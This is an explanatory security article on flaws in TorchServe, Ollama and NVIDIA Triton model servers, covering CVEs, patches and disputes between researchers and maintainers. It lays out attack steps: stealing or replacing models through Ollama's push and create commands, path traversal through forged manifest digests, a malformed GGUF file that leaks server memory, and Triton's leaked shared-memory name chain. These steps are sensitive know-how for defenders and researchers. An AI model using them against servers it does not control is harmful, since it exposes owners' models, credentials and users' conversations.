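PyTorch's developers released TorchServe 0.8.2 on 28 August 2023, closing the hole in the YAML parser, as OSV's *GHSA-4mqg-h5jf-j9m7* (2023) records. They added only a warning about download addresses, which appears when the operator leaves allowed_urls at its default. Oligo Security objected in October that a warning doesn't fix the request forgery, and told operators to set the management address to 127.0.0.1 and list their trusted download sites.

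Other organisations disagreed about whether the updates had resolved the flaws. A Meta spokesperson told The Register that the August patches had made the exploit chain "moot", according to Vumetric's *Trio of TorchServe flaws means PyTorch users need an urgent upgrade* (2023), which reproduces part of The Register's article. Amazon said that 0.8.2 resolved the issues. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore agreed with Oligo. Its *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* warned that the update did not resolve CVE-2023-43654 and that users themselves had to restrict the management port and the download addresses.

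In *ShellTorch Patch Availability*, a PyTorch forum post, Monroe asked when a full fix would be available, because his security team at Intel didn't want to patch twice. A TorchServe developer replied that version 0.8.2 had patched all the major issues and that the "just a warning" complaint referred to missing documentation changes, which the team had since made.

Oligo was right about the download addresses. The CVE record describes the change in 0.8.2 as a warning, and a server with the default settings would still have run a stranger's archive. Meta's statement holds for the attack through the YAML parser but not for the simpler one. The developers could reasonably answer that they can't know which sites an operator trusts, and the CVE record makes the operator responsible for the list. But they could have shipped TorchServe with an empty list, so that web downloads failed until the operator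 added a site.

### The changed bind address

PyTorch fixed the open port in October 2023. According to its *TorchServe v0.9.0 Release Notes* (2023), the release changed the default address from 0.0.0.0 to 127.0.0.1, changed the Docker commands to publish the ports only to the host machine, and fixed the path traversal flaw.

In the forum reply, the TorchServe developer describes the address change as a change to "documentation and examples", which may explain how the manual came to be wrong. TorchServe uses its built-in values only if it finds no configuration file, and the open address that Oligo found was in a configuration file that came with the project. The documented default probably applied only when TorchServe ran without a configuration file, and most people who followed the guide probably got the open address.

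Upgrading doesn't necessarily close the port, because installing a new version normally leaves the operator's configuration file unchanged. If that file sets the management address to 0.0.0.0, the new version will listen there too.

### The flaws of 2024

Kroll's researchers then found two more flaws, which PyTorch's developers fixed in TorchServe 0.11.0. AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024) lists versions 0.3.0 to 0.10.0 as affected by both.

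CVE-2024-35198 affected operators who had followed the advice to restrict allowed_urls. TorchServe compared the requested address with the permitted patterns as text, so an address that began with a permitted folder and then used ".." to step out of it could pass. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-35198* (2024), the check also failed to stop TorchServe from saving a file from such an address in the model store. The sender could then register the file by name, which left no web address for TorchServe to check. Since version 0.11.0, TorchServe has looked for characters such as ".." before downloading anything.

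CVE-2024-35199 left the same commands exposed through gRPC. TorchServe accepts management commands over both HTTP and gRPC, on separate ports, and the 2023 fix covered only the HTTP ports. *CVE-2024-35199* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes both gRPC ports, 7070 for inference and 7071 for management, as open on every network interface by default. Amazon says this applies only to servers started without Docker. An operator who upgraded to 0.9.0 after ShellTorch and checked port 8081 could still have had management commands open to strangers on port 7071.

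### Tokens and disabled registration

Since version 0.11.1, released in July 2024, TorchServe by default requires a secret token with each request and rejects commands to register or delete models once it is running. Both changes apply to HTTP and gRPC.

At startup, TorchServe creates three keys and writes them to a file in the folder where the operator started it. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*, one key is for inference, one is for management and the third renews the other two. The inference and management keys expire after 60 minutes by default, but the renewal key in PyTorch's sample file has no expiry time. The tile factory could give the inference key to its production-line software and keep the management key for its engineers. A thief who got into that software could then send photographs to the model but couldn't replace it.

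Kroll's researchers had defended the earlier lack of a login by arguing that checking a password could slow down inference. That argument hardly applies to management commands, which operators send rarely, and separate keys let operators protect one interface without the other. But the tokens expire hourly, which is a nuisance for automated systems, and operators can turn them off with one option at startup.

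The tokens stop outsiders who send requests over the network, but they don't stop code already running on the server, because a worker running under the same account can probably read the key file.

The block on registration would have stopped the ShellTorch attacks even on a server with an open port and no tokens. TorchServe now loads only the models that the operator names at startup and returns an error to later registration requests. According to PyTorch, an operator can turn registration back on from the command line or in the configuration file, but can't turn it off from the command line if the file enables it. PyTorch's documentation doesn't describe the block as covering the command that changes a model's default version, so someone with the management key can apparently still switch between versions that the server has already loaded.

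Sources conflict on whether 0.11.1 also restricted download addresses. Kroll's article says that it did, and that TorchServe won't load remote models until the operator sets allowed_urls. Two pages of PyTorch's final documentation say that it didn't. The documentation isn't wholly reliable, since one of those pages still has an outdated sentence saying that TorchServe has no authentication of its own. But the two pages agree, and Kroll may have been describing the effect of blocking registration. An operator who turns registration on should set allowed_urls either way.

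| Version | Management commands accepted from | Download addresses | YAML parser and unpacking | Login | Registration while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8.1 and earlier | Every network | All | Both unsafe | None | On |
| 0.8.2, August 2023 | Every network | All, with a warning | Parser fixed | None | On |
| 0.9.0, October 2023 | Same machine over HTTP; every network over gRPC outside Docker | All | Both fixed | None | On |
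| 0.11.0, 2024 | Same machine | All; ".." bypass fixed | Both fixed | None | On |
| 0.11.1, July 2024 | Same machine | All, according to PyTorch | Both fixed | Tokens | Off |

The table shows the settings that came with each version. The entries for 0.8.2 and earlier come from the supplied configuration files and may differ from the settings of a server that used only the built-in values.

### Running TorchServe without security patches

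PyTorch's developers stopped maintaining TorchServe less than a year after they made these defaults safer. By May 2025 the project's front page had a notice that they planned no more updates, bug fixes or security patches, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. In August 2025 the developers archived the code, which makes it read-only. An Ecosyste.ms snapshot from June 2026 still shows 444 open issues.

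Existing installations keep working, and people can still download every release. Someone who follows an old tutorial that names version 0.8.1 will get all four ShellTorch flaws and both of the 2024 ones. SonicWall's *Critical TorchServe Vulnerability (CVE-2023-43654) Enables Remote Code Execution* reports an EPSS score of 92.37% for the flaw. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw anywhere in the world in the next 30 days, not the chance that a particular server will be broken into. The score suggests that attackers are still interested in old versions.

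The latest release, 0.12.0, fixes all the flaws described here, but it will become less safe over time even if nobody finds another flaw in TorchServe's own code. TorchServe depends on many third-party Java and Python libraries, which its developers used to update every month. The unsafe YAML parser was a known weakness in one of them. When researchers find the next such weakness, the library's developers may fix it within days, but no new TorchServe release will include the fix. An operator would have to replace the library and check that TorchServe still works, or patch and rebuild the server from the archived code.

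A company that sells a product containing TorchServe could do this work for its customers, as Amazon did with its container images in 2023 and 2024. In both years, however, Amazon made the repair by releasing new images with a newer version of TorchServe.

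## Copying models in and out over the network: Ollama

Unlike TorchServe, Ollama has a command that sends a model's weights elsewhere, which people use to publish their own models. The server has no login, so anyone who can reach it can use that command, along with the ones for downloading, creating, copying and deleting models. An outsider can therefore take or replace a stored model without exploiting a flaw. Researchers have also found flaws in the code behind these commands, some of which expose files, conversations and passwords.

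### How Ollama stores a model

Suppose a translation agency has trained an open model further on ten years of its own translations, and keeps the result in Ollama under the name "house-style". Ollama's packaging follows Docker's, so the model store holds two kinds of file:

- A blob holds one piece of content, such as the weights, the chat template or the system message. Its file name is its digest, a fingerprint that the SHA-256 formula computes from the content and that people write as 64 hexadecimal digits. If a single weight changes, so does the digest.
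- A manifest is a short text file that lists the blobs belonging to one model, with the type, size and digest of each. Its position in the folders gives the model its name, which consists of a registry, a publisher, a model name and a version tag.

When a translator asks for "house-style", Ollama looks up the manifest under that name and loads the blobs it lists. Models can share blobs, so if the agency makes a second version with the same weights and a more formal system message, Ollama adds only a few small files to the store and reuses the existing weights.

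This design makes management commands quick, because most of them mainly rewrite manifests.

| Command | What happens to manifests | What happens to blobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | The server saves the registry's manifest under the model's name | The server downloads those it doesn't have |
| Create | The server writes a new manifest | The server reuses existing blobs, or adds ones from files that the client uploaded |
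| Copy | The server writes the same manifest under a second name | Nothing |
| Push | The server sends the manifest to a registry | The server sends those the registry doesn't have |
| Delete | The server removes the manifest | The server removes those that no other model uses |

After a pull, Ollama computes each blob's digest and compares it with the one in the manifest. This detects files damaged in transit but not a malicious model, because whoever runs the registry supplies both the manifest and the files.

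### Taking a private model with push

The push command normally sends a model to Ollama's public registry, but people can also run their own registries, and the model's name determines which one receives it. An outsider who can send commands to the agency's server can list its models, use copy to give "house-style" a second name that includes the address of their own registry, and push it there. Publishing a model on a company registry involves much the same steps.

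The outsider then has everything needed to run the model: the weights, the template, the system message and any LoRA adapter. If the server uploads at 100 megabits per second, transferring 5 GB of files takes about seven minutes. The agency's copy stays in place, and the server keeps using it to answer requests.

The security company Oligo reported this to Ollama's maintainers in May 2024. According to its *More Models, More ProbLLMs*, published that October, an attacker could steal every model on a server with a single request. A push request names one model, so Oligo probably means one request per model.

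Many Ollama servers hold only open models that anyone can download, so a thief gains nothing by copying them. But when the cloud-security company Wiz scanned the internet for exposed Ollama servers in 2024, it found some with private models that weren't in Ollama's public library. A stolen model like "house-style" may also reveal something about the documents the agency trained it on.

### Replacing a named model

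An outsider can use the same commands to replace a model. If they create a model under an existing name, Ollama overwrites the old manifest with the new one. They can also delete "house-style" and copy a different model to that name. Either way, the agency's translators still request "house-style" but get answers from a different model.

The create endpoint accepts an existing model as its starting point, so with one small request the outsider could keep the agency's weights and change only the system message, for example to tell the model to leave out every sentence about prices. To change the weights as well, they can upload a file or have the server pull a model from their own registry.

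Oligo calls the second route model poisoning, which slightly overstates what pull does alone. A model pulled from an outsider's registry has that registry's address in its name, so people who ask for "house-style" still get the old model until the outsider also uses create or copy. Oligo's researchers also point out a cruder attack, in which the outsider keeps pulling models until the server's disk is full.

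None of this requires the server to be open to the whole internet. A DNS rebinding flaw, which Ollama fixed in version 0.1.29, let an outsider reach the full set of commands and, according to OSV's *GHSA-5jx5-hqx5-2vrj* (2024), delete a model.

### Did the maintainers accept these findings?

Oligo sent six findings to the maintainers, who confirmed four within three days. Those four now have CVE numbers. Two of them let an outsider crash or overload the server, and the other two reveal whether a particular file exists on it. The maintainers disputed the findings about push and pull. They replied that they recommend operators use a proxy or similar software to "filter which endpoints are exposed to end-users", where an endpoint is the address of one command on the server.

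The maintainers can reasonably argue that the commands aren't faulty and that the operator who opens the port decides who may use them. Ollama's own command-line tool works by sending these commands to the server, so the server has to accept them from somebody.

Oligo answered that this is "a dangerous assumption", because not everybody knows that they need to filter, and the documentation did not mention it. Ollama's instructions support Oligo's point, because an operator who copies the sample Nginx configuration gets a proxy without the filtering that the maintainers recommend.

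Oligo's researchers suggested moving the management commands to a separate port, and gave TorchServe and Triton as examples. Triton is a doubtful example, since it accepts management and inference commands over the same protocols, and TorchServe's separate port didn't stop the ShellTorch attacks. The change would still have helped Ollama, because its official Docker command publishes only port 11434. Management commands on a different port would have stayed inside the container unless the operator published that port too.

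The post also compares an open Ollama server with an open Docker socket, the connection through which programs control Docker. Someone who controls Docker can usually take over the whole machine, whereas Ollama's intended functions affect only models. The comparison therefore overstates what push and pull can do, although it was fair for servers with the flaw Wiz found.

Ollama didn't remove the behaviour. In early 2026, nearly two years after Oligo's report, researchers at another company, Cyera, used push to send a model to their own server.

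### CVE-2025-63389, the missing login

In December 2025 Ollama's missing login received its own CVE entry. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025), a copy of the entry in a public vulnerability database, several of Ollama's commands require no authentication and so allow "unauthorized model management operations". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rated the vulnerability 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The entry's description of the problem as an authentication bypass is misleading because Ollama has no authentication check to bypass.

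The databases disagree about which versions the entry covers:

- GCVE gives versions up to and including 0.12.3.
- Kodem's *CVE-2025-63389* extends the range to 0.13.5 and lists no fixed version.
- Snyk's *GHSA-f6mr-38g8-39rg Affecting ollama package* (2026), which covers the Ollama package in Wolfi, a version of Linux for containers, recommends upgrading to 0.14.0.

Ollama almost certainly did not add a login in version 0.14.0, though an operator could easily conclude from the last of these that it did. Ollama's documentation describes no such setting for the local server, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), which concerns a later flaw, notes that create and push still have no authentication in the standard version. The upper limits probably reflect the version that was current when somebody tested Ollama or updated the database, and a package maintainer may then have treated the next release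 as fixed.

The severity scores also differ. OSV's *GHSA-f6mr-38g8-39rg* (2025), which republishes GitHub's version of the entry, gives a score of 9.3 and counts no loss of availability. That omission matters to model owners because an outsider who can delete the only copy of a model can make it unavailable.

It is safest to assume that CVE-2025-63389 has no fix. The CVE describes the same design that the maintainers defended in 2024, and upgrading alone won't make the server require a password.

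### Probllama: a digest that Ollama didn't check

Wiz's researchers asked what a malicious registry could do to a server that pulled a model from it. They found a path traversal flaw, CVE-2024-37032, and named it Probllama.

Ollama used the digests in a manifest as file names when it saved blobs. It should first have made sure that each one really was a digest. Wiz's *CVE-2024-37032* traces the flaw to the missing format check: a real digest has exactly 64 hexadecimal digits, so it can't contain the dots and slashes of a file path. Without the check, the following could happen:

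1. An outsider sets up a registry and tells an Ollama server to pull a model from it.
2. The registry returns a manifest with a file path in place of a digest. The path leads out of the model store.
3. Ollama treats the path as the name of the blob and writes the registry's content there.

The outsider could now write files anywhere that Ollama's account had permission. Wiz's *Probllama* describes how the researchers also used this to read files. They placed their own manifest in the model store, which made Ollama treat it as an installed model. The manifest listed the path of another file on the machine as one of its "blobs". When they told the server to push the model, it sent them that file.

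Push could already copy out models in Ollama's store, but this also put other weights at risk. If the translation agency kept unfinished versions of its model in a separate folder on the same machine, and Ollama's account could read them, push would have sent them out like any blob. The same is true of files containing the passwords to a storage service.

The researchers then got their own code to run. In Ollama's official Docker container the server ran as root, the administrator account, so they could overwrite a system file that lists the libraries Linux loads into each new program. Ollama starts a new process to run a model when a chat request arrives, and that process loaded their library. The container limited the code's access to the host machine, but the model store is normally accessible inside it, so an intruder could read or change any model Ollama had.

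The default installation outside Docker was at less risk because it listened only locally and didn't run as root. Wiz says it also has a method for attacking servers that run without root privileges, but it hasn't published the method, so others can't judge how well it works.

Closing the port did not fully protect a server, because the files came from the registry and Ollama handled a pull the same way whether an outsider or the operator had requested it. If an operator pulled a model from a stranger's registry, the registry's owner could, in principle, have overwritten files on a server that accepted no outside connections.

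Wiz reported the flaw on 5 May 2024. The maintainers wrote a fix in about four hours and released it within days as version 0.1.34. Since then Ollama has rejected digests in the wrong format. The release covered only digests and didn't change which registries a server will pull from or push to. One of the flaws that Oligo reported two weeks later was another path traversal, through the model name in a push command. That flaw revealed only whether a file existed, and Oligo lists it as fixed in 0.1.46.

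GitLab's *CVE-2025-51471* (2025) describes how, in Ollama 0.6.7, a malicious registry could steal authentication tokens from a server that pulled from it. A token is a temporary credential that a program presents in place of a password. An attacker with a token for a private registry might be able to download models from it that the server had never stored.

### Bleeding Llama: a file that declared more data than it held

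The third way of getting data out of Ollama combines create and push. Researchers at the data-security company Cyera reported it in February 2026 and called it Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482). It affects versions before 0.17.1.

The flaw was in quantisation, which stores a model's weights as less precise numbers to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights needs 32 GB at four bytes per weight and 16 GB at two. Ollama's create command can do this conversion if the client asks for it.

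A GGUF file stores weights in blocks called tensors. Its header gives each tensor's shape, its number type and the position of its data in the file. Multiplying the dimensions of the shape gives the number of weights, so a 1,000 by 1,000 tensor has a million. Anyone can write a GGUF file with any shape in its header. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama didn't compare the number of weights calculated from the shape with the amount of data actually in the file.

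In the researchers' test, the file's header declared a million weights, which should take up 2 MB at two bytes each, but the file held only a fraction of them. Ollama read the real data and then kept reading whatever came next in the server's memory until it had a million numbers, an error called an out-of-bounds read. It converted all of them and saved the result as the weights of a new model.

Ollama's developers wrote the server mainly in Go, which normally stops a program that tries this. But Go lets programmers turn off the protection for a piece of code, usually for speed or to exchange data with other languages, and the developers had done so in the conversion code.

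The new model was useless as a model, but its weights file contained a copy of part of the server's memory. The researchers then used push to send it to their own server, as with any other model. Most conversions lose some detail and would have garbled the memory, so they chose a lossless one, which they could reverse to read the original bytes.

An earlier flaw in Ollama, one of those Oligo reported in 2024, was also an out-of-bounds read in the create command, triggered by a four-byte GGUF file. It crashed the server but leaked no data. Version 0.1.46 fixed it, but evidently the developers didn't add the same kind of check everywhere Ollama reads a GGUF file.

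### Prompts, keys and conversations

In a demonstration, Cyera's researchers had three people chat with Meta's llama3.1 model on one Ollama server, then recovered users' prompts, other models' system prompts, and environment variables from the server. GCVE also lists API keys and other users' conversations as data that might leak. Many programmers connect coding assistants to Ollama, so the server's memory can also hold source code and the contents of any files the assistant opened.

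The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported that an attacker could leak the server's "entire process memory". Cyera makes the same claim, but its demonstration doesn't show that all of the memory can be read. Each read covers the memory after one buffer, and the attacker can't choose what is stored there. They can try again later, when the contents have changed, or request a longer read, but a program that reads too far normally reaches memory it doesn't own and crashes. A patient attacker could probably collect a great deal from a busy server, but couldn't be sure of getting all of it.

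Nobody appears to have shown Bleeding Llama leaking weights. They are missing from Cyera's shorter advisory of the same name, which lists what an attacker can steal, and from the CVE entry. There are good reasons to expect little of them:

- The weights of a running model are mostly in the separate process that Ollama starts for it, or on the GPU. The flaw reads the memory of the main server process.
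- Two megabytes is 1/2,500 of a 5 GB model, and the outsider would have to work out where each fragment belonged.

Some weights do pass through the server process when it converts a model, so pieces of a recently converted model might still be in its memory. But a thief would have no reason to collect them, because an outsider needs both create and push to use Bleeding Llama, and with push they can already take the whole working model.

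The flaw matters to a model's owner mainly because the leaked environment variables may include the password to a storage service or private registry that holds other models.

### A fix without an announcement

Version 0.17.1 compares each tensor's declared position and size with the length of the file before reading anything, and checks the length again in the conversion code. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, gives 25 February as the release date. The CVE entry appeared at the start of May, about nine weeks later.

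Cyera's timeline explains much of the delay. Ollama took more than three weeks to acknowledge the report, compared with a few hours for Probllama, and then asked the researchers to request a CVE number themselves. They applied to MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, and had no result after almost two months. Echo, another organisation authorised to assign numbers, gave them one within days. The researchers had warned Ollama in February that users won't know a release is urgent unless it is marked as a security fix, and an operator who read about 0.17.1 in March had little reason to hurry.

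GCVE and Cyera disagree about who was exposed. By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1 when installed directly, as the CVE entry says, and on every network interface only in the official container. Cyera's two publications describe the container's default as Ollama's default in general.

### Has anyone fixed CVE-2026-5757?

At about the same time, a second researcher, Jeremy Brown, used AI tools to help find a memory leak in the same conversion code. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, disclosed the leak in April 2026 as CVE-2026-5757. Its note, *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), says that no patch is available and that CERT/CC couldn't reach Ollama. CERT/CC hasn't revised the note since the day it came out.

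Other organisations' records don't settle the question:

- MITRE's *CVE-2026-5757* names a single affected version, 0.13.5, from before the Bleeding Llama fix.
- Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) lists Red Hat's own products as unaffected, gives no fixed version of Ollama and advises restricting network access.
- The Fedora project, which makes a version of Linux, has an open bug report from Sharma (2026), in *CVE-2026-5757 ollama*. In mid-August its status was still "new", with the field for a fixed version empty.
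- OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5757* also has no fixed version, and no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.
- Vulners' *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* connects it with a security update from another Linux project, ALT Linux, which moved to Ollama 0.20.2 in April. That is weak evidence of a fix, because Vulners collects such links from many sources and this one doesn't show which change in Ollama solved the problem.

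Version 0.17.1 probably closed the leak. In that release, the developers added the check that CERT/CC's note recommends, which compares the file's description of its tensors with the actual amount of data. The dates are consistent with this, since CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera's report and before the fix. CERT/CC had no contact with the company, so it may not have known about the release, which nobody had announced as a security patch.

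The 0.17.1 release may not have fixed everything. The note mentions writing outside the permitted memory as well as reading, and MITRE's entry lists "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. The published description of the fix covers neither. These may be imprecise descriptions of the mistake that was fixed, or there may be a second mistake that the release left in place. Until Ollama or CERT/CC confirms a fix, operators can't rely on the version number alone and should treat the upload and create commands as unsafe to expose to anyone they don't trust.

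The bug-bounty site huntr, which pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software, lists several more reports from 2026 about Ollama's upload, pull and push functions. Some are awaiting a decision and may turn out to be wrong, and reviewers have marked others as duplicates of earlier reports.

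## From a leaked memory name to control of the server: NVIDIA Triton

Access to ordinary inference could be enough for an outsider to steal or replace a model on a Triton server, whereas on a TorchServe or Ollama server the outsider normally had to send management commands or get the operator to load something malicious. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described three flaws that together could let someone without a login take control of the server. The attack started with an error message that contained the name of a private region of memory.

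### How a request passes through Triton

Suppose a parcel company uses Triton to read handwritten addresses. Camera software at a sorting depot sends a photograph of each parcel and gets back the address as text. NVIDIA's *Triton Architecture* describes the route a request takes:

1. The front end accepts the request over HTTP or gRPC and passes it to the scheduler for the address model. Each model has its own scheduler.
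2. The scheduler may combine the request with others into a batch, because a GPU usually gets through several photographs faster together than one by one.
3. The scheduler passes the batch to the backend for that type of model.
4. The backend runs the model, and Triton returns the output.

Separate backends let one server run models from many frameworks. NVIDIA lists backends for PyTorch, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT and vLLM, among others, and developers can write their own. Triton normally loads each backend as a library into its own process, so a memory error in one backend can crash or corrupt the whole server.

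The Python backend consists of C++ code that runs inside Triton and a separate process, which NVIDIA calls the stub, that loads and runs the model's Python code. A Python process normally runs only one thread of Python code at a time, so using separate processes lets several Python models run at once.

Wiz studied the Python backend because it is popular and because several other backends, including Triton's vLLM backend, depend on it. An operator can therefore be running the Python backend without having chosen it.

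### What the load command accepts

Triton's control mode determines which models it loads at startup, as well as whether it accepts load and unload commands.

| Mode | Models that Triton loads at startup | Response to a load or unload command |
|---|---|---|
| NONE (default) | Everything in the repository | Error |
| EXPLICIT | Only the models the operator names; none if the operator names none | Triton carries it out |
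| POLL | Everything in the repository | Error |

In EXPLICIT mode, a load command needs little more than a model's name, but according to NVIDIA it can also include a new configuration for the model. *How to get model configuration from HTTP API*, a post by Scot on NVIDIA's developer forum, shows code that uses this to choose which version of a model Triton serves. Someone with access to the load command could do the same to switch the depot from its current address model to an old, less accurate version without changing any file in the repository, if the old version is still there.

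The load command can also include model files, so an attacker can use it to send new weights. The load function in zerohertzLib, a Python toolkit, accepts files for an "override model directory", which Triton uses instead of the model's usual one. The parcel company's repository would still hold the original model while Triton read addresses with the new weights.

A model for Triton's Python backend includes program code, so permission to upload model files nearly amounts to permission to run code on the server, as with TorchServe archives.

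NVIDIA tells operators in EXPLICIT mode to unload a model before loading an updated version. Requests that arrive between the two commands fail, so replacing a model this way may cause a short outage that somebody notices. POLL mode swaps models without an outage, but an outsider would need write access to the repository to use it.

In POLL mode, Triton also reloads a model when its label file, which names the outputs of a classification model, changes. If a second model at the depot sorted parcels into "deliver" and "inspect", someone who swapped the two names in the file would reverse every decision without changing the weights.

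### Shared memory for clients and for the backend

Programs usually have separate memory, but shared memory is a region that two processes can both open. On Linux it appears as a named file, which any process with the right permissions can open by name.

Triton offers shared memory to its clients to save time. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels takes up 36 MB at three bytes per pixel. If the camera software runs on the same machine as Triton, it can put the photograph in shared memory and tell Triton where to look, rather than send all 36 MB over HTTP. NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension* describes how:

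1. The client creates a region of shared memory.
2. It sends Triton a registration command with the region's name and size.
3. In an inference request, it names the region and gives the position and length of the photograph, and leaves out the photograph itself.
4. It can ask for the output in the same way. Triton then writes the answer into the region and omits it from the reply.

A second version of the feature does the same with GPU memory.

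Only a program on the same machine can create a memory region for Triton to use, but the command to register one arrives over the same network interfaces as any other request. A remote client normally has no reason to send this command. Triton would still accept it if it named an existing region.

The Python backend creates a shared memory region for its own use. Its C++ part and the stub exchange inputs and outputs through this region, which also holds the control data that the two processes use to coordinate.

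In Wiz's example, the name of this private region ends in a long random identifier. If Triton generates the identifier in the standard way, 122 of its bits are random, which gives about 5 × 10³⁶ possible names, too many to guess. But the secrecy of the name was the main thing that kept clients out of the region, because Triton did not separately check which regions a client could register.

### The chain from an error message to the backend

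The attack needed several steps, each of which depended on the one before:

1. An outsider sends the Python backend a very large request. The backend tries to enlarge its private region and fails, and the error message that Triton returns includes the region's full name. This is CVE-2025-23320.
2. The outsider registers that name through the public shared-memory interface, as if the region were their own. Triton accepts it without checking who created the region.
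3. The outsider sends inference requests that use the region for input or output. Triton reads from the private region in the first case and writes to it in the second. The CVE entries for this reading and writing are CVE-2025-23334 and CVE-2025-23319.
4. The outsider uses the write access to change the backend's control data, which can lead to control of the backend.

Wiz lists the three CVE numbers together without matching them to steps in the attack. The descriptions in NVIDIA's August *Security Bulletin* (2025) make the match fairly clear, since they include an out-of-bounds read through shared-memory data and an out-of-bounds write caused by a request.

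The outsider has no account on the machine and couldn't open the memory region directly, but Triton opens it for them with its own permissions. Security researchers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its permissions to reach something its user shouldn't have access to. Server-side request forgery is the same mistake, except that the outsider supplies a network address instead of a memory name.

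Wiz outlines two routes for the fourth step. Some of the control data consists of pointers, numbers that tell a program where in memory to find something. An outsider who changed a pointer could make the backend read or write outside the shared region. They could also forge the messages that the C++ part and the stub send each other.

The public evidence is weaker for this last step than for the others. Wiz withheld further details, and its post says the chain can "potentially" give complete control but doesn't describe a test in which the researchers ran their own code. But NVIDIA also lists remote code execution as a possible result of the write flaw, and a company has little reason to exaggerate flaws in its own product.

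The attack probably also required a server with a model that used the Python backend, because the leaked name came from that backend's error. The server probably had to run on Linux too, because the second step relies on the public shared-memory feature, and NVIDIA says in its 2024 documentation that this feature doesn't work on Windows. However, Particle News' *NVIDIA Releases Triton Server Version 25.07 to Patch Critical Python-Backend Flaws* describes a full takeover on both Windows and Linux, and NVIDIA's bulletin lists the individual flaws for both systems.

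### Why turning off model loading didn't help

The chain used inference requests and a command that registers shared memory. The outsider never had to load, unload or list a model, so the default NONE mode gave no protection. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Mistral AI Models*, the startup log of a server in NONE mode lists both kinds of shared memory as features. On its own, this is weak evidence that shared memory works in that mode, because the log also lists the model repository feature, whose load command fails there. But NVIDIA's description of the modes concerns only models and the repository, and nothing in it suggests that the modes affect shared memory.

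A secret key that covered only loading and unloading would have made no difference either. If the parcel company gave a courier firm access to the address model but rejected all outside management commands, someone at the courier firm could still have tried the chain, as long as the company's gateway forwarded registration commands along with inference requests. A gateway that forwarded only inference requests would have stopped the chain at the second step.

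### What control of the backend means for the weights

Reading the shared region isn't enough to steal a model, because the region carries inputs and outputs, not weights. A spy at the parcel company would see photographs and addresses.

Code running in the backend has the same access as Triton's account, so an intruder who controls the backend could copy every model in the repository, including those that use other backends.

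Replacing a model permanently also requires write access to the repository. NVIDIA's quick start for release 26.04 mounts the repository folder in the container without making it read-only, so code in the container may be able to overwrite the weights, depending on file permissions.

An intruder could also change a Python model's answers without altering its weights, because the outputs pass through the shared region on their way back to the client. This might not need the fourth step of the chain, although Wiz doesn't say whether its researchers tried it.

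### Severity scores for one flaw at a time

The scores for the three flaws come from CVSS, a standard system that rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how hard it is to exploit and how much damage it can do.

| Flaw | What it allows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23320 | A very large request reveals information | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-23319 | A request writes outside the permitted memory | 8.1 |
| CVE-2025-23334 | Altered shared-memory data causes a read outside the permitted memory | 5.9 |

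The first two scores come from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) and *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), and the third comes from BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover*. All three are below 9, where the "critical" range begins.

The write flaw's score shows how a chain of flaws can be worse than its parts. According to *CVE-2025-23319*, from Hungary's national cybersecurity institute (NKI), an attacker needs no login or user action, but the attack has high complexity. In CVSS, this means success depends on something the attacker doesn't control.

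A later Triton flaw, CVE-2026-24207, has identical ratings in every category except complexity, which is low. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) gives it 9.8. For flaws of this kind, the score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place:

- CVE-2025-23319, high complexity: 5.87 + 2.22 = 8.09, which becomes 8.1.
- CVE-2026-24207, low complexity: 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which becomes 9.8.

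The two scores differ only in attack complexity. NVIDIA doesn't explain its rating for the write flaw, but the obvious obstacle is that an attacker needs the name of the private memory region, which CVE-2025-23320 reveals. An attack that uses both flaws is therefore easier than either flaw's score suggests. A score of 9.8 for the chain might still be too high, since the attacker also has to turn write access into control of the server, which takes skill and may depend on the Triton version.

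The score for the leak, by contrast, understates the danger because it reflects only the information revealed, and the name of a memory region looks harmless in isolation. A developer who saw the name in an error message would probably take it for useful diagnostic detail. An operator who ranked flaws by score and put this one off would have left the first step of the attack in place.

Attackers may have had easier ways than this chain to take over a Triton server in the summer of 2025. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, the August bulletin also included three individual flaws with scores of 9.8, 9.8 and 9.1. The first two let crafted input overflow a buffer. With the third, a crafted HTTP request could open a reverse shell, a connection from the server back to the attacker that lets the attacker run commands. Wiz's chain shows more about the server's design, but operators had at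 least as much reason to worry about these three flaws.

### The fix in version 25.07

Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day. NVIDIA's bulletin and Wiz's post both came out on 4 August. Wiz told operators to upgrade both the server and the Python backend to version 25.07. The two are separate components, so someone with a custom-built installation could update one and forget the other.

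BeyondMachines lists 17 flaws from the same bulletin, six of which NVIDIA fixed in version 25.05 and two in 25.06. The other nine, including the whole chain and the three with the highest scores, remained in every version before 25.07.

According to Particle News, nobody had reported attacks using the flaws when the flaws became public. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, because the chain consists of valid requests to documented commands, and an operator who kept no records of shared-memory registrations could easily have missed an attack.

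### Earlier flaws in the load, logging and shared-memory commands

The 2025 chain used Triton's shared-memory interface, a feature for clients, to attack the server. Researchers had earlier found flaws in that interface and in Triton's administrative commands.

Triton's load command had a path traversal flaw, CVE-2023-31036. Anyone able to send load commands could make Triton access folders outside the model directory, which might let them run code or read other files. The flaw affected only servers in EXPLICIT mode, according to *CVE-2023-31036 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

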